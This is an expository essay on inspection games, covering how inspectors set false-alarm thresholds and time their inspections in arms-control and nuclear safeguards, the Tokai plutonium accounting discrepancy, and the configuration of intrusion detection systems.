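An inspector that can choose its threshold uses better technology just as often but demands stronger evidence. Suppose better instruments increase the distance between the two bell curves from three standard deviations to four. The inspector moves its threshold from 3 to 4 and still catches only half of all violations, which is enough to leave the inspectee indifferent between violating and complying. The false alarm probability falls from 0.135% to 0.003%, and the chance of a violation falls from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 57,000. The share of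 alarms that are true rises only from 18% to 22%.

O'Neill also applies his model to a real alarm from 1979, when an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion. Skeptics argued that the rough ocean there was an unlikely place for a secret test, but a government trying to hide one might choose an unlikely place for that reason. In O'Neill's model, a violation that is harder to carry out is less likely, and the inspector should demand more evidence before accusing anyone. But he treats the difficulty as given, so the model does not settle whether the inspector should demand more evidence when the violator can pick a difficult site in order to seem innocent.

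### Announcing the threshold

Avenhaus then considers a game in which the inspector credibly announces α before the inspectee decides. The inspectee complies if the announced rate is at least α0 and violates if it is lower. The inspector prefers the lowest rate that deters violation, because it causes the fewest false alarms. The inspector therefore announces α0, the same rate it would have used without an announcement, and the inspectee complies.

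At exactly α0 the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating. von Stengel justifies assuming that it complies by explaining that the inspector could otherwise announce a slightly higher rate, which would make compliance strictly better. He credits this argument to Avenhaus, Okada and Shmuel Zamir. In the example, raising α from 0.135% to 0.14% would lower the inspector's expected payoff by 0.00005 per inspection.

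In a million inspections without an announcement, the inspectee would commit about 584 violations. The inspector would catch 292 of them and raise 1,349 false alarms. With a credible announcement, there would be no violations and 1,350 false alarms. The total number of alarms falls by only 18%, but their predictive value falls from 18% to zero. If the inspector loses 2 from a detected violation and 21 from an undetected one, as in the previous section, its expected loss per inspection falls from 0.0081 to 0.00135. The inspectee does equally well in both cases.

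The inspector's losses do not affect the false alarm rate it announces, as long as a false alarm is less bad than a detected violation. An inspectorate that came to regard false alarms as twice as harmful would still announce 0.135%, because a lower rate would no longer deter. The inspectorate does need to know how much the inspectee stands to gain and lose, which is hard to estimate. However, Avenhaus and Okada point out that these payoffs matter only for choosing the false alarm rate, α. Once α is set, statisticians can look for the test that misses the fewest violations without knowing the inspectee's payoffs.

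An inspector who is uncertain about the payoffs has good reason to announce a rate above α0. Weissenberger observes that the inspector's payoff drops abruptly at the edge of the deterrence region, so setting the rate even slightly too low causes a large loss. In the example, at a rate just below α0, the inspectee is certain to violate and the inspector detects the violation half the time, for an expected loss of 11.5. Raising the rate to 1% increases the expected false alarm loss from 0.00135 to 0.01, but it also raises the detection probability to 75%, which deters any inspectee whose gain is less than three times its penalty.

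Avenhaus reports that arms control officials and political scientists have often criticized game theorists for assuming that a state might violate a treaty it has ratified. He replies that showing compliance is an equilibrium requires working out what would happen if the state did something else. The announced threshold leads to full compliance because the state has compared complying with violating.

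### Would the inspector follow up an alarm?

All of this depends on the inspectee believing the announcement. Once the inspectee has complied, every alarm is false, and the inspector loses e by acting on one and uncovers nothing. Weissenberger notes that an inspector who has induced compliance would be tempted to stop challenging the inspectee. In the example, stopping would reduce the inspector's loss by 0.00135 per inspection. But an inspectee that expected this would violate, and the inspector would lose 21.

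Avenhaus calls the announced solution a Nash equilibrium and Weissenberger says it is not one, but they are describing different choices. Avenhaus's inspectee plans to comply if the announced rate is high enough and to violate otherwise, so the inspector would lose by announcing a lower rate. Weissenberger considers the inspector's choice after the inspectee has complied and can no longer react. Whether an announcement works depends on whether the inspector can go back on it then.

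O'Neill doubts that governments can bind themselves to an announced threshold, because it would sometimes oblige them to make accusations that they did not believe and that might damage a valuable treaty. He argues that a sensible government would not make such an accusation unless some mechanism forced it to, and that modelers who cannot name the mechanism should not assume one exists. He therefore has the two sides choose simultaneously.

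The treaty itself could require the inspectorate to investigate every reading above a threshold. Avenhaus and Okada say that several international safeguards systems already notify the inspectee of their procedures in advance, but notice does not force the inspectorate to follow those procedures. A treaty duty would go further, provided that somebody else could tell when the inspectorate had ignored a reading. The inspected state would have little reason to complain that it had not been accused, so other parties to the treaty would probably need access to the readings.

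Another option is to remove the inspector's discretion. Von Stengel, following Maschler, imagines using a "roulette wheel" to determine, with a verifiable probability, whether an inspection takes place. This would stop an inspector from quietly skipping inspections, but it would not make anyone act on the results. The rule would also have to start an investigation automatically whenever a reading crossed the threshold. The inspector would then have to investigate even when it had other good evidence that the alarm was false. False alarms would be much easier to accept if the automatic response were a second measurement rather than a public accusation.

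Reputation might also keep an inspector to its word. Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, cite evidence that paper mills committed fewer water pollution violations after regulators fined other mills nearby. To explain such effects, they model a regulator that faces a series of firms and gains from convicting offenders. Repetition alone does not help, because each firm behaves as it would in a game played once. The result changes if the regulator also faces costs when it restarts inspections after a break, such as the cost of hiring specialists or setting up a laboratory.

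Suppose a conviction is worth 20 to the regulator, an inspection costs 1, and starting inspections after being idle costs another 2. In a game played once, firms offend with a probability of 15% if they know the regulator has been idle, but only 5% if they know it is already active. In the full model, firms learn what the regulator is doing only from convictions. After a conviction they offend less, because the regulator is probably still inspecting to avoid paying the start-up cost again. As time passes without another conviction, they become less sure of this, and offending gradually returns to its old level.

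This is only a partial answer for a treaty inspectorate. Dilmé and Garrett's regulator builds its reputation on convictions, and an inspectorate that deterred every violation would have no convictions. They also consider a regulator that cares only about reducing offenses, which is closer to the purpose of an arms control treaty. In one equilibrium of that version, the regulator never inspects. An inspectorate might instead build a reputation by investigating false alarms where other states can see it, but only if they take an investigation that finds nothing as a sign of diligence.

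Governments may also disagree about whether an alarm deserves a response. O'Neill examined a 1987 White House report that listed twelve definite or likely Soviet violations, and a rebuttal by the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. By his count, six of the disputes were mainly about facts. He points out that two rational groups can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence if they started with different expectations. In the example, a reading of 4 implies a 51% probability of violation for someone who started with odds of 1 in 1,700, but less than 2% for someone who started with odds of 1 in 100,000. Officials who are most confident that deterrence works will therefore see the least reason to respond to an alarm, even though deterrence depends on that response.

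### When the inspector does not know whom it faces

The predictive value falls to exactly zero only if the inspector knows the inspectee's payoffs and can deter it from violating. Suppose that most inspectees would gain as much from an undetected violation as they would lose from a detected one, but a few would gain nine times as much, and the inspector cannot tell them apart. Announcing a false alarm rate of 4.3% deters both groups, but it produces 32 times as many false alarms as a rate of 0.135%, which deters only the larger group. With the losses used above, the higher rate is worthwhile if more than about one inspectee in 200 belongs to the more tempted group. If fewer do, the inspector does better to announce a lower rate and accept some violations, so some of its alarms will be true.

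Weissenberger considers inspectees who differ more sharply. Some can be deterred, some violate whatever the inspector does, and some always comply. The inspector knows only how likely each type is.

Undeterrable violators make a threshold more credible because they give the inspector its own reason to act on alarms. If one inspectee in 1,000 always violates and all the others comply, the inspector's best threshold is 2.82. That threshold catches 57% of violations, which is more than enough to deter an inspectee with b = d, so the inspector needs no treaty duty or automatic rule to make it stick to the threshold. About 19% of its alarms are true, and all the true ones come from undeterrable violators. The inspector can deter the other inspectees without such a commitment as long as undeterrable violators make up at least about 1 in 1,700 of all inspectees, which is the violation rate in the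 equilibrium without an announcement. If they are rarer and the inspector cannot commit, enough other inspectees violate to bring the overall rate back to 1 in 1,700.

Inspectees that always comply have the opposite effect, because the inspector raises false alarms about states that never needed deterring. If there are no undeterrable violators and the inspector can commit, deterrence carries an expected loss of 0.00135 per inspection, however few inspectees it influences. The alternative is to let the deterrable inspectees violate and choose the threshold that best balances catching them against false accusations. With the same loss values, this gives a lower expected loss when fewer than about 1 inspectee in 13,000 is deterrable. The inspector would then use a threshold of about 3.7 and catch only a quarter of violations. Weissenberger shows that ignoring the readings is strictly best only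 if catching a violation does nothing to reduce the harm it causes.

He was writing as the Cold War ended, when some American specialists had begun to argue that strict verification was no longer worth its cost. His model supports their argument if the Soviet Union was likely enough to comply without any threat of detection. In the example, they would have had to be more than 99.99% sure that it would comply before giving up on deterrence.

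## Interim inspections at nuclear facilities

In the games so far, an inspection either catches a violation or misses it, and the timing of detection doesn't matter. In nuclear safeguards, detection has a deadline. The International Atomic Energy Agency's stated objective, which *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) quotes, is "timely detection" of diverted nuclear material. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the agency tries to inspect often enough to discover a diversion before the state could finish building a weapon.

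*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) describes how inspectors use bookkeeping to keep track of plutonium. They take the amount in the plant at the start of a period, add what has entered, subtract what has left, and compare the result with the amount they find at the end. Specialists call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero because of measurement errors, so the inspector has to set a threshold for raising an alarm.

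Avenhaus and Zamir show that if only the total diverted by the end of the year mattered, the inspector should add up the gaps for all the periods and test the sum. Every interim inventory cancels out of that sum because it ends one period and begins the next, so counting the plutonium in April and July would not improve the test in December. The reason to inspect during the year is to catch a violation sooner.

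### A violation that pays by the month

Avenhaus and Canty built a game around that purpose in *Playing for time* (2005). A violator gains d for each year that the violation goes undetected, or a proportional share for part of a year, and loses b when caught. (In the earlier games, d was a single gain from an undetected violation.) A conclusive check of the whole inventory at the end of the year exposes any violation, so a violator always loses b eventually. Before then, the inspector makes a fixed number of interim inspections, each of which may miss a violation or raise a false alarm. A compliant inspectee loses f for each false alarm. An investigation then clears the inspectee, and the game continues.

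The inspectee notices the inspections, so the best time to start violating is either the beginning of the year or right after an inspection. If there is one interim inspection, which catches half of the violations under way, and we ignore false alarms for now, the inspector should hold it at the end of April. A violation that starts on January 1 then has an even chance of lasting four months or the whole year, which averages eight months. One that starts right after the inspection also lasts eight months. Any other inspection date would let the inspectee violate for longer on average by choosing one of these two start times.

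In this game, an agreement fixes the number of inspections, so the inspector chooses only their dates and cannot stop inspecting. Full compliance can therefore be an equilibrium, unlike in the treaty game without an announcement. If the inspectee complies, every alarm is false, as under a credibly announced threshold.

### Two inspections a year

Experts at the agency and at Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had discussed unannounced interim inspections for some time, according to *On the Distribution of Unannounced Interim Inspections in Time*. A research project at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre analyzed them but considered only missed violations. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) added false alarms and solved the game for two inspections a year.

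In their example, each inspection misses half of all violations (β = 0.5). Without false alarms, the best times to inspect are a quarter of the way and halfway through the year. A violation then lasts six months on average, whether it starts at the start of the year, after the first inspection or after the second. The inspectee therefore complies if b is at least half of d.

If each inspection also gives a compliant inspectee an expected loss of 0.1d from false alarms (αf/d = 0.1), the best dates move from the beginning of April and July to the end of February and the middle of May (about 0.16 and 0.37 of the way through the year). Values in the table are in units of d, with b = 0.75.

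| Inspectee's plan | Expected gain before detection | Expected loss from false alarms | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violate from the start of the year | 0.425 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Violate after the first inspection | 0.525 | 0.1 | −0.325 |
| Violate after the second inspection | 0.625 | 0.2 | −0.325 |
| Comply all year | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

An inspectee that violates from the start never suffers a false alarm, because any later alarm will be true. False alarms therefore make an early violation relatively more attractive, and the inspector has to inspect earlier to offset this. False alarms also make compliance less attractive, so the inspectee now complies only if b/d is at least 0.625. The 2011 paper prints 0.575, an arithmetic error that Avenhaus and Krieger corrected in their 2020 monograph.

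The inspector could publish these dates in advance without losing anything, because the inspectee can always wait for an inspection and start a violation right after it. The monograph notes that the inspector may randomize around the same average dates but gains nothing by doing so.

In Avenhaus and Canty's game, the inspector chooses the second inspection date after seeing the result of the first inspection, whereas in the 2011 game the inspector fixes both dates at the start. The equilibrium dates and both sides' payoffs are the same in the two games, even though the flexible inspector seems to have an advantage, since a false alarm, once cleared up, proves that the inspectee has complied so far. Avenhaus and Krieger suggest that the inspectee adjusts its strategy to cancel this advantage, but they admit that the explanation has a weak point.

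### Can planners ignore false alarms?

The 2011 paper concludes that false alarms may cause technical and organizational problems but that "for planning purposes they may be ignored". Its argument is that false alarms affect the best inspection dates only through αf/d, which should be very small.

The value of αf/d in the paper's example, 0.1, is not very small. The loss from a false alarm, f, must be smaller than the loss from a detected violation, b. With b at 0.75d, αf/d can therefore reach 0.1 only if the false alarm probability, α, is above 13%. At the conventional rates of 1% and 5%, αf/d could be at most 0.0075 and 0.0375. The last column of the table below shows what happens if the inspector ignores false alarms and keeps to the original dates.

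| αf/d | Best inspection dates | b/d needed with the best dates | b/d needed with dates of 0.25 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.0075 | 0.24 and 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0.0375 | 0.22 and 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 and 0.37 | 0.625 | 0.70 |

The advice is sound for two inspections a year. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best dates move by two or three days, which is negligible for planning. At 5%, they move by up to 12 and 17 days. An inspectee with b/d = 0.75 complies in every row, even if the inspector keeps the original dates. Adjusting the dates makes a difference only for an inspectee near the borderline, such as one with b/d = 0.65 in the last row.

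Leaving out false alarms is much less safe for a long series of inspections. Planners may have good reason to want a long series, because each visit can be less thorough if there are more of them. The monograph considers a facility with 100 items, of which a violator would have to falsify three. To bring the average detection time down to 2.9 months, inspectors could visit four times a year and check 40 items each time, or visit seven times and check 18. Seven visits would take 126 checks in total, compared with 160 for four. This calculation leaves out false alarms, as models of simple item checks usually do. If the inspectors took measurements instead and each visit had a 5% false alarm probability, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would rise from 19% with four visits to 30% with seven.

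Another example in the monograph shows how these losses can add up. Over ten months, a violator gains 11 a month and loses 20 if caught. Each inspection catches 20% of violations and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, in which case the inspectee loses 10. The expected loss from false alarms is 0.5 per inspection, so αf/d is less than half a percent when d is the 110 that a violator could gain over the whole period. Without false alarms, 23 inspections would deter the inspectee.

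With false alarms, no number of inspections deters a violation at this penalty. Even with 42 inspections, deterrence requires a penalty of about 23, and with more than 42, the formula would put the first inspection before the period begins. With 42 inspections, a compliant inspectee would expect to lose 21 from false alarms, which is more than the penalty for violating. A planner should therefore compare b with the total expected loss from false alarms across all inspections before ignoring them.

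### Choosing the false alarm rate

In the monograph's examples, the bell curves for compliance and violation are 1.5 standard deviations apart. A false alarm rate of 5% then gives a detection probability of 44%, and a rate of 1% gives 20%. With two inspections a year, cutting the rate from 5% to 1% raises the b/d needed for deterrence from 0.53 to 0.71, even if false alarms do the inspectee no harm. Avoiding false alarms can weaken deterrence far more than the false alarms would.

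The best rate is easiest to find with one interim inspection. If it takes place at time t, a violation that starts right afterwards gains d(1−t) before the year-end check. This must not exceed b, so t must be at least 1 − b/d. A later inspection would only give more time to a violator who starts in January, so the inspector should choose exactly this date. The January violator then expects to gain d − b(1−β) and lose b, while a compliant inspectee loses fα. Compliance is at least as good when

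1−β ≥ (d − b + fα) / b

Raising α increases both sides of this condition, because an alarm that triggers more easily catches more violations but also harms more inspectees who comply. The table shows which false alarm rates deter an inspectee with b = 8 and f = 4.5.

| Gain from a year undetected (d) | Inspectee sees each inspection | Both sides fix their dates in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | above 0.4% | above 0.4% |
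| 12 | 8% to 88% | above 4.6% |
| 14 | no rate deters | above 11% |
| 16 | no rate deters | 25% to 69% |
| 17 | no rate deters | no rate deters |

As the gain from violating increases, deterrence first works at any false-alarm rate above a threshold, then only within a band of rates, and finally not at all. In the game without timing, every rate above α0 deterred violation as long as a false alarm hurt the inspectee less than a detected violation. Here there is also an upper limit, because a violator keeps whatever it gained before detection. For example, suppose the gain is 12 for a full year and the inspector always raises an alarm. The inspection takes place a third of the way through the year, so a violator gains 4, then loses 8, and ends up with −4. A compliant inspectee ends up with −4.5, so it would do better by violating.

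In the right-hand column, the inspectee cannot see the inspections, as might happen with remote surveillance, and must choose in advance when to start a violation. The inspector picks a random date in the earlier part of the year. The mathematician Diamond solved this game in 1982 for inspections that never err, and Rothenstein and Zamir, among others, extended it to imperfect ones. If a single inspection always detects a violation, secrecy reduces the average detection time from 50% of the year to 37%. Secrecy can also deter an inspectee that no visible inspection could deter. The monograph's graphs for the secret version do not match its printed parameters, so the right-hand column uses the monograph's formulas for that version with the parameters of the visible one.

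As in the treaty game, an inspector who can commit should announce the lowest false-alarm rate that deters, but Avenhaus and Krieger say that nobody has yet applied this procedure. Inspectorates instead use conventional values such as 1% or 5%. In the table, a rate of 1% deters only the inspectee that gains 9. A rate of 5% also deters the one that gains 12, but only if the inspections are secret. Avenhaus and Krieger add that practitioners have not raised the problem of false alarms in connection with the timing of inspections.

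### Detection goals in practice

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that the agency aims for a detection probability of 90–95% for the most sensitive nuclear material. Reaching this with a 5% false alarm rate takes much better measurements than those in the monograph's examples. The bell curves would have to be 2.9 to 3.3 standard deviations apart, rather than 1.5.

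Designers of new instruments adopt similar targets. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) examines whether a detector could show within 30 days that only five of a site's six reactors were still running. Its targets are at most 5% false alarms and 10% missed alarms. The study warns against treating the reading as the sole indicator of a diversion and chooses 30 days partly to leave time for further inspections.

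Meeting a detection goal does not guarantee deterrence. In the visible version of the game, even an interim inspection that never errs fails to deter an inspectee whose yearly gain is more than twice the penalty. If false alarms are negligible, k interim inspections deter any inspectee whose yearly gain is below b[1 + k(1−β)], where b is the penalty and β is the probability that an inspection misses a violation. Two inspections that each catch 45% of violations therefore deter as well as one that catches 90%, so inspection goals need to cover frequency as well as detection probability.

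The steady monthly gain is also a simplification. A state that needs several months to turn plutonium into a weapon may gain almost nothing from a violation discovered in the first few weeks, but a great deal from one that lasts long enough. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) models this case with a "critical time", which is how long a violation can continue before detection comes too late to serve the agreement's purpose.

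### Missing plutonium at Tokai

The timed game assumes that the year-end check is conclusive and that an investigation settles every false alarm. Both assumptions can be far from true at a real plant. One example is Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms, so about 3% of the expected plutonium was missing. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that this was enough for 25 nuclear bombs, although an official blamed measurement problems and miscalculation for most of the gap. The shortfall averaged about 8 kilograms a year over 25 years, which is enough for one bomb a year by Dawn's figure.

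Two months later the government reduced the figure to 59 kilograms. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the science ministry blamed a computational error and said no plutonium had been lost or taken away. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reported that the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, was confident that nobody had diverted any. Some of the evidence took years to obtain. The agency had inspected the plant since 1977 but did not agree with Japan on random sampling of the liquid waste in the plant's storage tanks until 1996, seven years before the corrected total.

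The corrected gap was still equivalent to about seven bombs, so diversion could not have been ruled out from the accounting records alone. The agency also had its own verification data, which it expected the corrected amounts to match. Detecting the loss of 8 kilograms in a year with 90% probability and a 5% false alarm rate requires a standard deviation of no more than about 2.7 kilograms. That is 1% of the plant's average yearly output, and a bias of the same size repeated every year would look like a slow diversion.

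Plutonium can also be unaccounted for while still inside the plant. In 1994 Japanese officials confirmed that about 70 kilograms had collected as dust on a fuel production line at Tokai, inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle the material. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that officials admitted this only after heavy criticism from an American campaign group.

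The game treats the harm from a false alarm as a one-time loss, f, to the inspectee. At Tokai, the discrepancy led to years of sampling, new measurement techniques and headlines about missing bombs. The suspicion eventually ended, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2025) reports that the agency again found all of Japan's nuclear material to be in peaceful use in 2024.

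## Computer intrusion detection: when some attackers are deterred and others are not

An intrusion detection system searches the records of what users and programs have done on a company's computers and raises an alarm when something resembles an attack. An analyst then has to find out whether it was one. These systems can raise thousands of alarms a day, while a nuclear inspectorate may have to explain a few a year.

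Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that because intrusions are rare, the false alarm probability is what limits the usefulness of an intrusion detection system. He imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so the violation rate is 1 record in 50,000.

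Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm probability of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At that rate, 58% of alarms would be true if it caught only 70% of intrusions. If the false alarm probability rose to 1 in 1,000, only 2% of alarms would be true, even with perfect detection. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events a day, which would mean about 100 false alarms for every two true ones. A lone security officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expected the officer to soon learn to ignore them.

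He compared published tests with his requirement and found that several detectors had false alarm probabilities 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few came close to the requirement. But in the largest evaluation, detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the systems.

### Alarm loads in 2026

Analysts still face large numbers of false alarms. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, collected 15,060 alerts in one week from one detection tool on a real company network that also ran other tools. Six detection rules produced all of the alerts, and the only known attack that week was one the researchers simulated.

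Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, say that security analysts face tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Many of the others are "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate. For example, an administrator's backup script may copy files the way a thief would.

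One response to false alarms is to write exceptions into the rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist. Each one may also help an attacker who learns about it avoid detection. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* instead proposes waiting-time policies, a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. In Axelsson's example, where 2% of alarms are true, a second alarm about the same event would raise the chance of an intrusion to 95% if the two alarms were independent. They often won't be, because a backup script that sets off one alarm will probably set off the next.

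Axelsson calls his intrusion rate subjective and suggests that later work might derive it from a model of intruders. His calculations keep the rate fixed, so a better detector changes the alarms but not the number of attacks. In practice, a better detector might deter some attackers, such as an employee who is thinking of copying the customer database and knows that the company monitors its computers.

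### When a detector deters

In *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005) found that when hackers respond to a detector, a firm benefits from it only if the detection probability is high enough to deter hacking. That critical value depends on what hackers gain and lose. Below it, hacking continues and the firm is worse off than with no detector.

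*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) presents the version of the model that is easiest to follow. The firm first configures its detector. Users then decide whether to hack, while the firm decides how often to investigate users who have set off an alarm and users who have not. Investigations cost money but always reveal whether the user hacked, and hackers are penalized only if an investigation exposes them. In the notation of the treaty game, the critical detection probability is d/(b+d), the same probability the treaty inspector needed when false alarms did the inspectee no harm.

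Suppose a hacker gains four times as much from an undetected hack as they lose from a detected one, so the critical value is 80%. A hack does 20 in damage. An investigation costs 1 and recovers 10 of that damage, so the firm wants to investigate anyone more than 10% likely to be hacking. The detector's readings follow two bell curves whose means are two standard deviations apart.

| Detection probability | False alarm probability | Users who hack | Alarms that are true | Firm's expected loss per user |
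|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 10% | – | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2% | 18% | 83% | 2.8 |
| 79% | 12% | 32% | 76% | 4.2 |
| 80% | 12% | 1.7% | 10% | 0.3 |
| 90% | 24% | 2.8% | 10% | 0.6 |

When the detection probability is 80% or more, the firm can deter hackers by investigating only users who set off an alarm. The firm does equally well whether or not it investigates these users, so 10% of alarms are true at every detection probability in this range, much as in the treaty game with a fixed test.

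Below 80%, even investigating every alarm does not deter hackers, so in equilibrium the firm also investigates some users who have not set off an alarm. As with O'Neill's improved indicator, it does this only if violations are common enough to outweigh the evidence of innocence, which here is the lack of an alarm, so more than 10% of all users hack.

A manager who judged the detector by the share of its alarms that are true would choose the 50% setting, which is worse than having no detector. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu explain that the detector always helps the firm aim its investigations better, but below the critical value it also increases hacking, and the harm from this outweighs the benefit.

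They show that the best setting is exactly the critical value. Aiming for that value is risky for a firm that can only guess at hackers' gains. In the example, setting the detection probability one percentage point too low multiplies the loss by 12, while setting it ten points too high less than doubles the loss. As with Weissenberger's treaty inspector, it is safer to err on the side of too many false alarms.

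The harm from a weak detector also depends on how many users are willing to hack. *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) uses an earlier version of the model, in which only some users are dishonest and the others never hack. Suppose 5% are dishonest in the example. Without a detector, investigating would not be worthwhile, so all the dishonest users would hack and the firm would lose 1.0 per user. The 50% detector would not deter any of them, but it would catch half, and the firm's loss would fall to 0.8. A detector can therefore be worth having even if it deters no one, when potential hackers are so rare that the firm would not investigate without it.

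### Setting the detector from last year's attacks

Firms often choose a threshold by estimating how common attacks are and weighing the expected cost of false alarms against that of missed attacks. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, describe this method for medical tests and other uses, and stress that choosing a threshold sensibly requires knowing the base rate. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, call it the decision theory approach and object that it assumes fraudsters do not react. They find that it frequently sets the detection probability too high or too low, and that firms usually have lower costs with game theory.

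In the example, 10% of users hack before the firm installs a detector. If the firm treats that rate as fixed, it should investigate any reading that is more likely under hacking than under honest use. This gives a detection probability of 84% and a false alarm probability of 16%. The setting is slightly stricter than necessary, but it deters most hackers, and the share of users who hack falls to 2%.

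The next year, the firm updates its estimate to 2%. Investigating most alarms now looks like a waste of time, so the firm raises the threshold, and the detection probability falls to 56%. That is below the critical 80%, and hacking rises to 20%. The year after, the firm lowers the threshold again and overshoots, raising the detection probability to 92%. Each year's estimate is accurate, but it describes how users behaved under the previous threshold.

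Cavusoglu and Raghunathan allow for an exception when the firm and the users move simultaneously and the two methods recommend similar settings. Decision theory then costs the firm the same as game theory or less. They also concede that the attack rate is easier to estimate than hackers' gains and losses, which game theory requires.

Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007) replied in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* that decision theory was not at fault. The mistake in the example was to put last year's rate on every branch of the decision tree. If each setting instead leads to the users' best response to that setting, an analyst will reach the same answer as a game theorist whenever the firm moves first. A single decision tree is not enough when both sides move at once and have to randomize, because each side's probabilities depend on the other's.

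They also corrected the 2004 solution for the case where the firm moves first. In that solution, users strictly preferred honesty to fraud. In the corrected equilibrium, users are indifferent between the two but nobody commits fraud, as under the announced threshold in the treaty game.

### Inspectees with different gains

If all potential violators have the same gain, an announced rule deters either all of them or none. Suppose instead that their gains differ. The inspector announces a threshold, examines everyone and acts on every alarm. Rearranging the treaty game's condition for deterrence shows that an inspectee violates only if its gain d is greater than

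d* = [b(1−β) − fα] / β

A higher detection probability raises b(1−β) and lowers β. Both changes increase d*, provided the expected loss from false alarms stays small. Each increase in d* deters more inspectees, leaving only those with larger gains undeterred.

Some of the remaining violators may have gains below d*. People can underestimate the risk. Someone who believes the detection probability is 50% when it is 91% will apply a much lower cutoff than the true one. Others violate by mistake, such as an employee who installs a forbidden program without knowing the rule. *A game-theory approach to configuration of detection software with decision errors* (Gao, Zhong and Mei, 2013) includes such gaps between intended and actual choices in a detector game, for both the firm and the user.

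The next example has 10,000 inspectees, with b = 9 and f = 1 as in the treaty game. If nobody checked, 1,000 would violate: 600 with a gain of 5, 300 with a gain of 18, 80 with a gain of 45, and 20 who violate whatever the rule is. The two bell curves are three standard deviations apart. The inspector again loses 1 from a false alarm, 2 from a detected violation and 21 from an undetected one.

| False alarm probability | Detection probability | Violators | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Inspector's total loss |
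|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135% | 50% | 400 | 200 | 13 | 94% | 4,610 |
| 1% | 75% | 100 | 75 | 99 | 43% | 770 |
| 5% | 91% | 20 | 18 | 499 | 3.5% | 570 |

The cutoff d* rises from 9 in the top row to 27 and then 93. The share of alarms that are true falls from 94% to 3.5%, partly because a lower threshold flags more compliant inspectees and partly because fewer violators remain. If all 400 had kept violating under the strictest rule, 43% of alarms would have been true. Deterrence accounts for the rest of the drop, from 43% to 3.5%.

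The inspector's loss falls in each row even as its alarms become less trustworthy, but this doesn't continue indefinitely. A false alarm probability of 20% would produce about 2,000 false alarms and catch at most two more violators, so the total loss would rise to about 2,040. The calculation also treats every violation as equally harmful. If the people with the most to gain also do the most damage, the 20 who remain account for more of the harm than the calculation assumes.

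The inspector also has to act on every alarm its rule covers, as it said it would. Under the strictest rule, an alarm just above the threshold has only a 0.3% chance of being true, and this inspector would rather not act on an alarm with less than a 5% chance. If it could quietly ignore its weakest alarms, its detection probability would fall to 66% and d* to about 17. The 300 inspectees with a gain of 18 and the 80 with a gain of 45 would then start to violate.

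### When a rise in predictive value is good news

Suppose the inspector using the strictest rule buys a better instrument, which moves the two bell curves from three standard deviations apart to four. The inspector keeps the detection probability at 91%, so the same 20 people violate and 18 of them are still caught. False alarms fall from 499 to 41. The share of alarms that are true rises from 3.5% to 31%, and the total loss falls from 570 to about 115.

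The inspector could have raised the share further, to 94%, by returning to the most lenient rule with the old instrument, but then 400 people would violate. The number of confirmed violations helps tell these two changes apart, since it stays at 18 with the better instrument and rises to 200 with the lenient rule. It is only a clue, because confirmed violations would also increase if violating became more profitable for some outside reason.

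Ranking alerts better can have the same effect as using a better instrument. Uetz and colleagues tested a method that gives each alert a risk score, based partly on how many alerts the same machine has produced recently and how varied and unusual they are. Averaged over eight sets of alerts, a randomly chosen true alert had a 92% chance of outranking a randomly chosen false one, compared with 72% when they ranked alerts by the severity level of the rule that triggered them.

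If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, these averages would put the curves for true and false alerts 2.0 and 0.8 standard deviations apart. An analyst who wanted to see 84% of the true alerts would then have to review 16% of the false ones instead of 57%. The improvement might shrink once attackers learned how the scoring works, because they could spread their actions over more machines and days.

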